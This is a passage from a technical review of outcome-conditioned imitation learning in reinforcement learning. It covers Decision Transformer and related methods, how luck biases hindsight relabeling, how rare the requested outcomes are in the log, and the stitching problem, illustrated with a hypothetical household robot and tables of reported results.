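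Someone who wants only one outcome can use a simpler solution. They can request that outcome in every new episode, so that no other requests enter the average. With exact updates, repeating the process then leads to the best policy for that outcome.

### Whether policies deliver the return requested

Later tests of return-conditioned policies are less encouraging than the early results that Chen and colleagues reported for DT.

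Emmons and colleagues trained an *RvS* policy on a log of the two-legged walker that combined recordings from a mediocre policy and an expert. They requested returns across the whole range, but the returns the policy achieved matched one of the two groups in the log, with nothing in between. A request for 100 produced about 70, while a request for 110 produced 105. A user would have to find out by trial what return each request produces.

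*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* examines why DT strays from its target. A transformer combines the pieces of its input using weights that add up to 1, so weight on one piece leaves less for the others. In a DT trained to control a four-legged walker, the first layer gave most of the weight to states and very little to returns. As a result, the policy kept earning reward at much the same rate after it had earned what the user requested. The remaining target, which should reach zero at the end of an episode, fell in a nearly straight line to far below zero for every target tested.

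The paper's redesigned network, RADT, keeps returns apart from states and actions. One added component looks only at the recent series of returns. Another rescales and shifts the network's representation of each step's state and action using that step's return. With this design, the remaining target leveled off near zero.

The team tested seven evenly spaced targets covering most of the range of returns in each log. On a scale where the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100, the average error on 12 locomotion datasets fell from about 19 with DT to about 11. On the Atari game Qbert it fell from 184 to 41. The redesign barely helped on a log of a two-legged runner controlled by a single mediocre policy, where the error fell only from 36.9 to 36.3. A network can't learn much about the effect of different targets if the log contains little variety.

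*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* tests a wider range of requested returns, from the lowest to the highest on the benchmark's scale. Its own method, Q-ALIGN DT, adds a value function to training. The method compares the action for one requested return with the action for a slightly different one, and penalizes the network when the higher request produces the action with the lower estimated value. The paper also tests QT and QCS, two related methods that push the policy toward actions with high estimated values.

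| Method | Average error in following requests | Total score on nine datasets when asked for high returns |
|---|---|---|
| DT | 21.4 | 685 |
| RADT | 18.6 | – |
| QT | 34.2 | 809 |
| QCS | 32.8 | 812 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 9.0 | 857 |

QT and QCS scored far higher than DT, but their scores matched the requested scores less closely because they tend to be high whatever the user enters. A benchmark that reports only the best score would not show this mismatch.

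RADT's advantage over DT is also much smaller here than in its own paper. On one log of the two-legged runner, RADT's error was 1.8 and DT's was 7.2 in RADT's paper, but 50.2 and 30.9 in the newer test. The two papers measure error differently, but the main reason for the change is probably the range of returns requested. The requests in RADT's paper were mostly for returns that the log contained, while the newer test also covers returns far above them.

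Even when a policy achieves the requested return, that input may also control other aspects of its behavior. The runner's reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort, so a user can try to set its speed through the requested return. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* tests this on a speed-matching task that the policies weren't trained on, converting each target speed to a return by simple interpolation. Q-ALIGN DT scored −142 and DT scored −765, where 0 would be a perfect match. The best method trained on the task, which was also given short demonstrations, scored −39.

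In a simulated medical benchmark used by Pei and colleagues, the same kind of input controls how aggressively a policy treats patients. Changing the requested return trades clinical benefit against the risk of adverse events, so a clinician who reads it only as "how well the patient should do" would overlook its effect on risk.

### Someone still has to write the labeling function

Early papers on these methods made optimistic claims about how much relabeling could replace. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019) treats relabeled trajectories as expert demonstrations, on the grounds that each one is optimal in hindsight for the goal it reached. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) argues similarly that actions with mediocre returns are "optimal" supervision for a mediocre policy. If any behavior is a good example of something, then perhaps nobody has to specify a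 goal in advance or demonstrate how to reach it.

The second half of that is mostly right, because relabeling produces training examples without an expert. But the averaging problem shows that "optimal in hindsight" overstates how good those examples are. A fast trip through corridor B shows one way to be fast, but not the best way.

Someone has to choose which outcomes to use as labels for recorded behavior. On the mazes where Emmons and colleagues found that goal labels beat value-based learning, policies trained with those labels scored 53.5, while policies trained on the same logs labeled with average future reward scored 25.6. On a set of kitchen tasks, the scores were 54.0 and 1.0. Goal labels did better partly because the researchers knew that the reward depended on reaching certain places or finishing certain subtasks, and they put that extra information into the labels.

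Even when the task seems obvious, the designer has to decide what counts as success. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of teaching a program to move far to the left or far to the right along a line. The designer could label every position left of the start as a success for "left", or count only the far end and treat the rest as failures, which in practice means discarding them. The stricter definition worked better with plenty of data and worse with little, so the best definition for training depended on the size of the log as well as on what the user wanted. They take the list of tasks as given and name the choice of tasks as a limitation.

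A learned judge can take over the labeling, but people still have to provide the examples or ratings that train it.

Relabeling lets the designer look at the recordings before settling on a definition. They can start with "fast", watch the 55 trips that qualify, and tighten the definition if the robot cut a corner too closely on some of them. But if the corridors were empty in every recording, the designer would not see that the definition fails to account for people.

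## Outcomes that owed something to chance

Suppose the household robot once reached the charger in 20 seconds because somebody had left the kitchen door open. The label "20 seconds" is correct. A policy trained on this episode can copy the turn toward the kitchen, but the door will usually be shut. Russo (2026) points out in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that selecting successful episodes favors both good actions and lucky events, while imitation can reproduce only the actions.

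### A safe payment and a gamble

Brandfonbrener and colleagues show how badly this can go with a single decision. One action always pays 0.9. The other is a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. If the behavior policy chose each action half the time, 200 recorded choices would typically look like this:

| Action | Paid 1 | Paid 0.9 | Paid 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
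| Safe | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Gamble | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0.1 |

All ten episodes with a return of 1 came from the gamble, so when a user asks for a return of 1, outcome-conditioned imitation gambles every time. It earns 0.1 on average, while the behavior policy earned 0.5. This meets the request in a narrow sense, because gambling is the only way to get exactly 1. But someone who enters the highest return in the log usually wants a high average return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes these two goals as different optimization problems.

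The problem remains even when the gamble is less random. In the general version, the gamble gives a reward of 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise, while the safe action always gives 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, a policy asked for a reward of 1 still gambles, so it averages 0.01 when it could have had a certain 0.99.

The user could avoid the gamble by asking for 0.9. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give an example in which no request works. Both actions pay either 1 or nothing, and the behavior policy rarely chose the better one:

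| Action | Times chosen | Paid 1 | Paid 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 90 | 9 | 81 | 0.1 |

Half of the episodes with a return of 1 came from A and half from B, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 picks each action half the time and gets an average return of 0.5. Always choosing A would average 0.9. Conditioning on 0, the only other return in the log, is worse because the policy then picks A only about 1% of the time. More data would not change these proportions. Value-based learning would compare the two actions' average returns and choose A.

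### When conditioning on success helps

Even so, 0.5 is much better than the 0.18 that the behavior policy earned in that example. Russo proves how large such an improvement is for outcomes that either happen or don't. For a single decision, the relative improvement equals

(standard deviation of the actions' success rates / their mean)²,

with each action weighted by how often the behavior policy chose it. For A and B this is (0.24/0.18)² = 1.78, and 0.5 is indeed 178% higher than 0.18. In longer tasks the improvement is at least this large. If the actions barely differ, the policy barely changes. With success rates of 49.5% and 50.5% and equal use of both actions, conditioning on success raises the overall rate from 50% to only 50.005%.

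The guarantee covers only the outcome in the label. In the gambling example, the policy doubled the chance of getting exactly 1, from 5% to 10%, while its average return fell sharply. Russo describes a labeling rule that keeps the labeled outcome aligned with the average return. It scales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then marks each episode as a success with a probability equal to its return. About 90 of the 100 safe choices and 10 of the 100 gambles would count as successes, so a policy asked for success would play safe 90% of the time and earn 0.82 on average. The rule requires no estimates, but it doesn't find the best policy.

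A common alternative is to count every return above a cutoff as a success. Russo tested this on an invented problem with 100 actions. One reliably returns about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often return close to 0 or 1. Moderately high cutoffs did much better than the random labels because the reliable action passed them most often. With the highest cutoffs, the policy tended to choose volatile actions and did worse than the behavior policy.

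### A jump to a random room

Goal relabeling with HER has a related problem, even though it uses value-based learning. In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) construct a counterexample by adding one action to an environment, which sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. They prove that HER overestimates the value of this action for every goal, from every state in which the agent can still move. In their experiments, HER learned to take this action every time.

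Imagine that the household robot has such an action and lives in a house with ten rooms. It has jumped 1,000 times, 100 times with each room as its goal. HER stores every jump once with the original goal and once with the room where the robot landed. These are the stored examples for the bedroom:

| Why the goal is "bedroom" | Jumps | Landed in the bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| The robot was trying to get there | 100 | 10 |
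| The robot landed there, so HER relabeled the jump | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 200 | 110 |

The true chance of landing in the bedroom is 10%, but the estimate from the examples is 55%. With four relabeled copies of each jump instead of one, the estimate would be 82%.

HER chooses the replacement goal by looking at where the robot ended up, so the goal contains information about the next state. The usual argument for swapping goals assumes that the next state doesn't depend on the goal, which is true of a goal chosen before the robot moves. Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, call the resulting problem survivorship bias. If a random event can stop the robot from reaching a goal, HER picks that goal in hindsight only when the event didn't happen.

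The bias disappears in a deterministic environment, where an action in a given state always has the same result. Selecting steps by their outcome can't distort the mix of next states when there is only one possible next state. Blier and Ollivier prove that HER is then unbiased, provided that every goal is reachable from every starting state. This helps explain why HER works so well on simulated robot arms. Other biases can remain. *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Chen, 2023) studies one that arises in methods that add up rewards over several recorded steps.

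Many real environments are only nearly deterministic. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) analyze outcome-conditioned imitation that alternates between collecting data and training. They prove that, in several classes of finite problems, this method reaches requested goals nearly as well as possible if the environment is close enough to deterministic. They also describe a random environment in which a tiny change in the probabilities makes performance jump. They note that Schmidhuber acknowledged the problem with chance in his original 2019 proposal and suggested using expected returns instead.

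### Giving lucky steps less weight

USHER, the method of Schramm and colleagues, keeps HER's replacement goals but weights the examples to cancel the bias. It draws a share α of the goals at random and the rest from later in the trajectory. Leaving out some details, the weight of a step from s to s′ with goal g is

W = f(g|s,a) / (α · f(g|s,a) + (1 − α) · f(g|s′)),

where f(g|s,a) is the probability that a state drawn from the rest of the trajectory matches g, given the current state and action, and f(g|s′) is the same probability once the next state is known.

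In the jumping example, half of the 200 goals were chosen without looking at the outcome, so α = 0.5. Before the jump, the chance of landing in the bedroom is 0.1. A jump that lands there gets a weight of 0.1/(0.05 + 0.5) = 0.18, and a jump that lands elsewhere gets 0.1/0.05 = 2. The 110 successes then count as 20 and the 90 failures as 180, which gives a success rate of 10%, the correct value. The randomly drawn goals are essential because all the failures come from them.

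To compute the weights, a network has to learn which goals the robot is likely to reach later, given the goal it was pursuing and the number of steps left. Large weights make training noisy, so Schramm and colleagues limited them, and got the best performance by keeping them between about 0.77 and 1.3. Limiting the weights brings back some of the bias. For the 200 jumps, these limits would lower the estimate only from 55% to 42%.

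Even with limited weights, USHER did better than HER in environments with randomness. A simulated car trained with HER ran a red light, while one trained with USHER waited. A simulated robot that had to throw a ball, with a 50% chance of wind, succeeded 75% of the time with USHER and 55% with HER. A wheeled robot could take a shortcut that was sometimes blocked. In simulation, it succeeded almost every time with USHER and about half the time with HER. A physical robot succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts with USHER and 4 of 10 with HER, but that is too few attempts to show much. USHER matched HER on deterministic robot-arm tasks. It needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update.

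Blier and Ollivier's solution credits each visited state with reaching itself and draws all other goals independently of the trajectory, instead of choosing them in hindsight. This removes the bias but makes learning noisier. The method handled the freezing jump but, unlike HER, failed to learn to push a box with a robot arm.

### Labeling with the average of similar episodes

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) label each episode with the average return of similar episodes instead of its own return. If we group the choices between A and B by action, every episode with A gets the label 0.9, including the one that had a return of 0, and every episode with B gets 0.1. A policy conditioned on a return of 0.9 then always chooses A.

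Forming the groups is difficult in longer tasks. Paster and colleagues prove that imitation can reliably produce an outcome only if selecting the episodes with that outcome leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. Their method, ESPER, trains two networks against each other to approximate this condition. One assigns each trajectory to a group, and the other predicts the next state from the history and the group. The grouping network is trained to make that prediction harder, so that the groups contain no information about luck, while keeping the groups useful for predicting the robot's actions. A third network estimates each group's average return, which becomes the label.

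The team tested ESPER on three games of chance. One offers a choice between two gambles that lose money on average and a safe payment of 1. In Connect Four, the opponent has a 20% chance of failing to play in the rightmost column, so a player can sometimes win just by stacking pieces there. The last is a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048. The table gives the highest average score that each method reached, where 1 is the maximum:

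| Game | Decision Transformer | Value-based learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

For Connect Four, the paper's text gives the Decision Transformer only 0.2. On 2048, the Decision Transformer did no better with all 5 million logged steps than with 5% of them, as one would expect if luck was the problem. ESPER's scores were also closer to the requested ones.

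ESPER depends on a good model of the environment, and its results can vary with the training settings and the groups it finds. Paster and colleagues didn't test it on other kinds of labels, such as goal images, whose average may make little sense.

### Removing luck from the label

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, identify two more weaknesses of ESPER. The method checks for luck in the next state but not in the reward. It also gives two very different behaviors the same label if their average returns are equal, so a policy given that label may mix the two.

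Their alternative is to let a network learn the label z from the trajectory, under the constraint that

MI(rₜ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0 and MI(sₜ₊₁; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0.

MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps predict another. Once we know what has happened so far and what the robot is doing now, z must not help us predict the next reward or state. It may still contain information about later actions, which the robot controls.

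Besides the label and the policy, the method must also learn how much information z carries about luck, which labels are likely from a given starting state, and the average return V(z) for each label. When the policy is run, the software draws many labels and gives the policy the one with the highest V. Yang and colleagues prove that the policy's true average return equals V(z) if the log reflects the environment's real probabilities, training is perfect and the constraint holds exactly.

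In Yang and colleagues' version of the choice between A and B, the method came close to the best possible reward at every probability they tried, while return-conditioned imitation chose each action half the time. They also tested the method on a simulated frozen lake, where the agent sometimes slips sideways. When the logged actions were good, it did about as well as the Decision Transformer. When they replaced 70% of those actions with random ones, the Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation, while the new method still performed reasonably well. It also did better on simulated robots with added noise, especially the more complex ones. They acknowledge that it doesn't solve stitching.

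The method loses some of the convenience of relabeling because a person no longer chooses what z means. A user can't enter "bedroom" or "−9" and has to rely on V to find a suitable label.

### Mazes with random exits

Recent tests show that chance still causes trouble for goal-reaching methods. *OGBench* (2024), a set of benchmark tasks for learning to reach goals from fixed logs, includes mazes with teleporters. Each teleporter sends the robot to one of three exits at random, one of which is a dead end. In some logged trips, the teleporter was a very good shortcut because the robot happened to come out at a useful exit.

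Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven earlier methods on these mazes with their own, called BGP. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Robot and log | Best earlier method | BGP |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, trips to goals | 53 | 90 |
| Four-legged robot, short fragments | 39 | 92 |
| Four-legged robot, noisy exploration | 53 | 93 |
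| Moving point, trips to goals | 45 | 99 |
| Moving point, short fragments | 44 | 98 |

BGP trains a network to predict the next five steps and uses the network's uncertainty to find places where the robot's future can branch. It builds a map from these places. Before planning a route through one of them, it estimates how far the goal is from each place that recorded trajectories reached from there. If one branch makes the goal unreachable, BGP drops the connection. Replacing this rule with an ordinary distance estimate lowered the success rate from 91% to 44%.

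The team also varied the number of teleporters from zero to four. When both methods were trained on a log of trips to goals, adding teleporters substantially lowered the success rate of HIQL, an earlier value-based method, while BGP's stayed high.

BGP is more cautious than the other repairs because it rules out bad branches instead of averaging over them. Taken literally, its rule would reject even a shortcut that fails once in a thousand trips, if the log contained the failure. This caution suits a maze with a dead end, but someone in a hurry might accept the shortcut's risk.

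### What a late label asks for

A user who enters "bedroom" wants the robot to reach the bedroom, but imitation training teaches the policy to act as the robot did in episodes where it got there. In a deterministic environment, a perfectly trained policy will still reach the bedroom, though perhaps by a slow route. Where chance affects the outcome, the policy may repeat an action that rarely leads there.

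The difference is easy to overlook when the label is chosen afterwards, because every episode is a success at whatever it achieved. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) criticizes goal-conditioned imitation for using relabeled episodes only as positive examples. It proposes also learning from an episode's failure to reach its original goal, so the 90 jumps that missed the bedroom would count against jumping. But this works only for goals the robot was pursuing at the time. If the designer thinks of a new goal later, the log contains no failed attempts at it.

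Averages are easier to adapt to a reward chosen late. ESPER learns its groups without using the reward, so a designer who changes the reward could in principle keep the groups, recompute their averages and retrain only the policy. For the 20-second drive, the average would include the times when the robot turned toward the kitchen and found the door shut. If the robot went that way only once, the log doesn't show whether the open door was luck.

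## How often the log must show the outcome requested

Suppose chance plays no part, and the household robot always reaches the charger in 20 seconds if it turns toward the kitchen. A policy that learns by outcome-conditioned imitation still needs examples of 20-second trips. If the log contains only one among ten thousand slower trips, the network is unlikely to learn what was different about it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues analyzed how a policy's performance depends on how often the requested outcome appears in the log. They found that useful outcomes can be so rare that no log of realistic size would contain them.

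### A bound on the shortfall

Their main theorem concerns requests for a return. Assume that each step earns between 0 and 1 point, that the data are unlimited and that the network fits them perfectly. If a user requests the return f(s₁) in the starting state s₁, and the policy then earns J on average, the theorem states that

average of f(s₁) − J ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H².

The three symbols on the right have these meanings:

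- H, the horizon, is the number of steps in an episode.
- α is the outcome frequency. From every starting state, at least a share α of the behavior policy's episodes have exactly the requested return.
- ε measures how far the environment is from deterministic. Whatever the state and action, the reward or the next state differs from the usual one with probability at most ε.

The theorem also requires consistency, f(s) = f(s′) + r, which means the request falls by the reward r as the robot moves from s to s′. The Decision Transformer meets this condition by subtracting each reward from its target.

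The ratio ε/α appears because flukes matter more when the requested outcome is rare. If a log has 10,000 episodes and one of them reaches the requested return by a fluke, that episode is 0.1% of the examples when 1,000 episodes have that return, but 10% when only 10 do. One factor of H appears because something can go wrong at any step, and the other because a single mishap can lower the return by up to H points.

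With H = 20 and ε = 0.0001, the theorem limits the shortfall to 0.48 points out of a possible 20 when the outcome frequency is 0.1. When the frequency is 0.001, the limit is 40 points, twice the maximum possible shortfall, so the theorem provides no useful guarantee at that frequency.

In a fully deterministic environment, ε is 0, so the shortfall is also 0 for any α above 0. Requesting a return that one episode in a billion achieved would then work, but only because the theorem assumes unlimited data.

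### When the log is finite

A second theorem bounds the gap between a policy trained on a finite log and the ideal one. The bound grows with the square of the horizon and in proportion to 1/α. Here α must hold in every state where the policy receives a request. The bound also grows if the ideal policy often visits states that are rare in the log.

The dependence on α arises because training minimizes the network's average error over all the outcomes in the log. An outcome that follows 0.1% of visits to a state has about 0.1% of the weight in the average there, so the network can be badly wrong about that outcome while its overall error is small.

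More data helps slowly. The part of the bound that depends on the log's size shrinks with the fourth root of that size, so halving that part takes 16 times as many trajectories, and making up for an outcome that is ten times rarer takes 10,000 times as many. The number needed may be lower in practice, because Brandfonbrener and colleagues don't know whether the fourth root is necessary. A network may also learn about rare high returns from common low ones, as it did with running speeds absent from the log.

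### Ten billion episodes for one good decision

Brandfonbrener and colleagues then build a deterministic environment in which α shrinks exponentially as episodes get longer. An episode starts with a choice between two branches. On the good branch, one action earns 1 point each time the agent takes it, and the behavior policy takes it with probability 0.1. On the poor branch, the corresponding action earns half a point, and the behavior policy takes it with probability 0.5. Any other action ends the run of rewards.

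The best plan is to enter the good branch and keep taking the rewarding action. But in a log of this behavior, most returns come more often from the poor branch. Earning k points takes k lucky choices on the good branch, with a probability proportional to 0.1ᵏ. On the poor branch it takes 2k lucky choices, with a probability proportional to 0.5²ᵏ, or 0.25ᵏ. Each additional point requested therefore lowers the odds of choosing the good branch by a factor of 2.5. In a 20-step episode, a policy given a request for 9 points would choose the poor branch thousands of times as often as the good one.

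Requests above H/2 points avoid this problem because the poor branch can't produce them. But a recorded episode has such a return with probability at most 0.5 × 0.1^(H/2), so it takes on the order of 10^(H/2) episodes to record one. That is 10 billion episodes for H = 20, and doubling the horizon squares the number.

Value-based learning doesn't need a high-return episode in the log here. If the behavior policy takes both branches equally often, about one episode in 20 contains the step that earns a full point. That step also shows that the agent can take the same action again, so the Bellman equation adds up the rewards of repeating it.

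### One random walk, three rewards

To find out whether neural networks run into the same problem, Brandfonbrener and colleagues simulated a point moving on a plane, with a goal region in the center. The behavior policy was a random walk that tended to drift toward the top right. It was not trying to reach the goal. They sampled 100 trajectories of 400 steps and considered this behavior under three reward functions:

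- The dense reward is 1 in the goal region and decreases gradually with distance from it.
- The sparse reward is 1 in the goal region and 0 everywhere else.
- The "ring of fire" reward is 1 in the goal region, −1 in a ring around it and 0 everywhere else.

Three invented walks show how much the choice matters:

| Walk | Ring of fire | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the ring and the goal (20 steps in the ring, 5 in the goal) | −15 | 5 | 180 |
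| Clips the ring (8 steps) | −8 | 0 | 150 |
| Stays far away | 0 | 0 | 60 |

With the ring of fire, the walk that stays outside it has the highest return, so a policy conditioned on the best return in the log would learn to avoid the goal. A good policy would cross the ring quickly and stay in the goal, earning 1 point per step for most of the episode. A random walk almost never does this, because the ring is larger than the goal and the walk spends more time in the ring.

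The team trained two return-conditioned policies, the Decision Transformer and the simpler network from *RvS*. With the ring of fire, neither achieved a positive return. Both also struggled with the sparse reward, but less so, because every walk with a positive return had at least reached the goal. The sparse label gives no information about the other walks. *QHyer* (2026) makes the same criticism of return labels, which are identical for all failed trajectories when only success earns a reward. With the dense reward, both policies did well, though not as well as IQL, a value-based method.

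This is direct evidence that the same recorded behavior can support some labels and not others. The random walk visited the same kinds of places and took the same kinds of actions whatever the reward, and the environment was deterministic, so neither missing actions nor luck can explain why the policies succeeded with one reward and failed with another. The rewards differed in how often the log contained a useful return and in how informative those returns were about the way to the goal. Poor tuning is also an unlikely explanation, since the team reported each method's best setting and tried extra ones for the Decision Transformer. The experiment is small, with three training runs per method, but the failure matches the theory's prediction.

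A designer who chooses a reward after the behavior is recorded can count how many trajectories achieve each return before training anything. But the count covers only returns that occurred. Someone who saw a maximum of 0 in the ring-of-fire returns could not tell from them that several hundred points were possible.

Imitation works better than value-based learning when a log contains only a few good demonstrations. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the Decision Transformer beat both value-based methods at manipulating a pen with a simulated hand when the log held only 25 human demonstrations. Value-based learning performed well again when the log held 5,000 trajectories from an expert policy.

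### Why imitation doesn't stitch

A high return can also be missing because the log contains its parts only in separate trajectories. For instance, the log contained the household robot's −4 route to the charger only as parts of two different drives. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use an example with three states, s₀, s₁ and s₂, to show why return-conditioned imitation can't, in general, stitch such parts together.

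Every episode has two steps, and the log combines two sets of recordings:

| Start | First action | Second action | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀, half of the episodes | Goes to s₂ | Bad action | 0 |
| s₀, the other half | Goes the other way | No reward available | 0 |
| s₁, all episodes | Goes to s₂ | Good action | 1 |

From s₀, the best plan is to go to s₂ and take the good action there. Both steps are in the log, but never in the same episode. No logged episode earned a return of 1 from s₀, so the log has no example of that outcome for a user who requests it there. If the user requests 0, the policy goes to s₂ half the time. It has earned nothing by then, so the requested return is still 0 and it takes the bad action. More data of the same kind would not fix either problem.

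The user could avoid this by requesting 0 in s₀ and then 1 in s₂, which breaks the consistency condition but succeeds half the time. This fails with a Decision Transformer that conditions on the whole history, because no episode that began in s₀ continued with the good action.

Networks sometimes appear to stitch by accident. In one test, the log contained walks from the starting area toward the top of a plane, and walks from the left side to the goal. The *RvS* policy did almost as well as the value-based methods, while the Decision Transformer failed. Adding walks from the starting area to the right made the *RvS* policy fail too. It had been following the most common behavior until it reached a place where the return label was informative, and the new walks changed which behavior was most common.

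Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, prove that the problem can occur even if the log contains every action in every state. A return label records only the sum of the rewards. Zhou and colleagues construct two environments with different rewards whose logs contain the same combinations of state, action and return. A policy that learns only from these combinations, and reads only the current state, must fail in at least one of the environments. The weakness is still a standard criticism of return-conditioned imitation, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the method may struggle if the combined path never appeared in the data.

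### Putting learned values into the labels

One solution is to replace the recorded returns with better ones. Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2023), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, first train a value function V on the log. They then go through each trajectory from the end to the beginning and compute new labels:

new label of a step = its reward + the larger of (the next step's new label, V of the next state).

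If the robot did worse after some point than V predicts it could have, the prediction replaces the recorded result. We can apply this rule to the household robot's two original drives, using the correct values: −3 in the corridor, −2 in the kitchen and −1 in the living room.

| Drive and move | Recorded return | New label |
|---|---|---|
| First: hall to corridor | −9 | −4 |
| First: corridor to kitchen, left of the chair (collision) | −8 | −8 |
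| First: kitchen to living room | −2 | −2 |
| First: living room to charger | −1 | −1 |
| Second: hall to corridor | −23 | −4 |
| Second: corridor to kitchen, right of the chair | −22 | −3 |
| Second: kitchen to bedroom | −21 | −21 |

A user can now request −4 in the hall. After one move the request becomes −3, and the only example with that label in the corridor passes the chair on the right. In the kitchen the request is −2, so the policy goes to the living room and then the charger. Although the policy learns by ordinary imitation, it produces a drive that the log doesn't contain.

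Yamagata and colleagues compared their method (QDT) with the Decision Transformer (DT) and with CQL, which supplied QDT's value estimates. CQL deliberately underestimates returns so that it is less likely to predict one the robot can't achieve.

| Task | CQL | DT | QDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, log of random episodes | 40.0 | 15.9 | 42.2 |
| Large maze, reward only at the goal | 49.6 | 2.3 | 31.0 |
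| One-legged hopper, whole reward at the end | 23.3 | 57.3 | 50.7 |
| Two-legged walker, whole reward at the end, log of mixed quality | 3.2 | 51.6 | 29.6 |

The new labels helped a great deal on the first two tasks, which require stitching. Discounting the labels in the same way as CQL's values raised QDT's score in the large maze to 62.0. In another test, the team removed the best trajectories from a log of the hopper. QDT beat the best remaining trajectory once the team had removed 40% or more, but DT never did.

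The last row shows the risk of relabeling with CQL's value estimates. CQL overestimated the value of most states in that log, so many labels were returns that the recorded actions couldn't lead to. Making CQL more conservative raised QDT's score to 46.9, still below DT's.

With QDT, the requested return doesn't have to occur in the log, as long as the log contains the individual steps and enough data for value-based learning to estimate what follows them. A recorded return depends only on the trajectory and the reward function, but a QDT label may be a prediction about a different continuation from the one recorded. A designer who changes the reward has to learn new values before relabeling the log and training the policy.

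### Requesting the best return recorded from each state

In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) keep the recorded returns and change the requests. In each state, their method requests the highest return that any logged trajectory achieved from that state onward, regardless of what the robot has earned so far. In the three-state example, it requests 0 in s₀ and 1 in s₂, so it succeeds half the time. They prove that in deterministic environments the method does at least as well as any consistent request.

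It doesn't always find the best combination. In the household robot's corridor, the best recorded return is still −8, so the robot hits the chair. For such cases, Liu and colleagues propose relabeling the log backwards using a rule like QDT's, but with the best return in the log instead of a learned value. One pass gives the right-hand route a label of −3, which is enough here. In a deterministic environment, H − 1 passes are always enough to find the best policy that uses only actions from the log. This closes the theoretical gap with value-based learning, but repeated relabeling is itself very similar to value-based learning.

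With many states, a network has to estimate the best recorded return, and the rarity of that return matters again. Liu and colleagues have the network estimate a high percentile of the returns from each state. They tested this in a maze where only some trajectories reached the goal and the method had to combine the others with them. When 10% of the trajectories reached the goal, the 95th percentile worked and the 85th failed, presumably because the 85th fell among the returns of unsuccessful trajectories. When only 1% did, they needed the 99th. A designer therefore needs some idea of how rare the good outcome is before choosing the percentile.

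On nine locomotion datasets, the method raised the *RvS* policy's total score from 524, with the best of three fixed targets, to 602. It did little for a four-legged robot in a medium-sized maze, where stitching matters most. Scores there stayed below 4 out of 100 with either the *RvS* network or a Decision Transformer. Adding a learned value function raised the score to about 50. These experiments used the version without repeated relabeling, so they don't show whether more passes would have closed the gap. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when chance affects the outcome, since the best recorded return may have been luck.

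### Simulating the missing trajectories

Zhou and colleagues fill the gap in the log with simulated trajectories. They train one network to predict the next state and reward, and another to imitate the behavior policy. Running the two together produces new trajectories, some of which join parts of different recordings. They keep the new trajectories with a higher predicted return than anything in the log and train a return-conditioned policy on them.

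In a maze where the best recorded return was 71.8, this policy averaged 91.5 and the Decision Transformer averaged 57.2. On a pick-and-place task whose two halves appeared only in separate trajectories, the method succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 22% for CQL.

The good combination must still occur, but it can now occur in simulation. If it is merely uncommon, a computer can generate examples overnight. In the two-branch environment with 20 steps, however, the simulated behavior policy would still need about 10 billion episodes to produce one good example. The method also relies on accurate predictions, and Zhou and colleagues leave environments with randomness as an open problem.

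### Repeating the best trajectories

When the requested return does occur in the log, but rarely, a designer can make it more common in training. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rebalancing Return Coverage for Conditional Sequence Modeling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two frequencies. One, α\*, is how often the log shows the return of the best possible policy. The other, α, is how often it shows the return that the user actually requests, which may be lower. They prove that the policy falls short of the best one by at most

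(1/α\* + 3)H²ε + (1/α + 1/α\*)H²C,

where C is a constant between 0 and 1. The second term remains even in a deterministic environment, and a log that lacks either kind of return makes it large.

Bai and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the policy toward the actions in expert trajectories. They show that, for a common type of policy, the penalty is equivalent to giving each expert trajectory extra weight in ordinary imitation. If 1% of trajectories are expert and each counts ten times, they carry about 9% of the total weight in training. The full method, RVDT, also favors actions with high estimated values.

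| Version | Average score on three locomotion tasks |
|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 100.6 |
| With duplicated expert trajectories | 103.7 |
| With the penalty | 104.0 |
| With estimated values | 104.1 |
| With the penalty and estimated values (RVDT) | 109.1 |

Duplicating trajectories worked nearly as well as the penalty, and combining the penalty with estimated values worked best. In three mazes with sparse rewards, RVDT averaged 194, compared with 14 for the Decision Transformer and 170 for QT, which also uses estimated values. In the largest maze for the four-legged robot, RVDT scored 10, while IQL scored 47.5.

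Extra weight increases a rare trajectory's influence on the network, but ten copies of one drive still show only one route through one set of states. The effect also depends on which trajectories the designer treats as expert. If none of the random walks had a positive return with the ring of fire, the walks with the highest returns would be those that stayed away from the goal, and repeating them would train the policy to stay away more reliably.

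## What the log must contain for a reward chosen later

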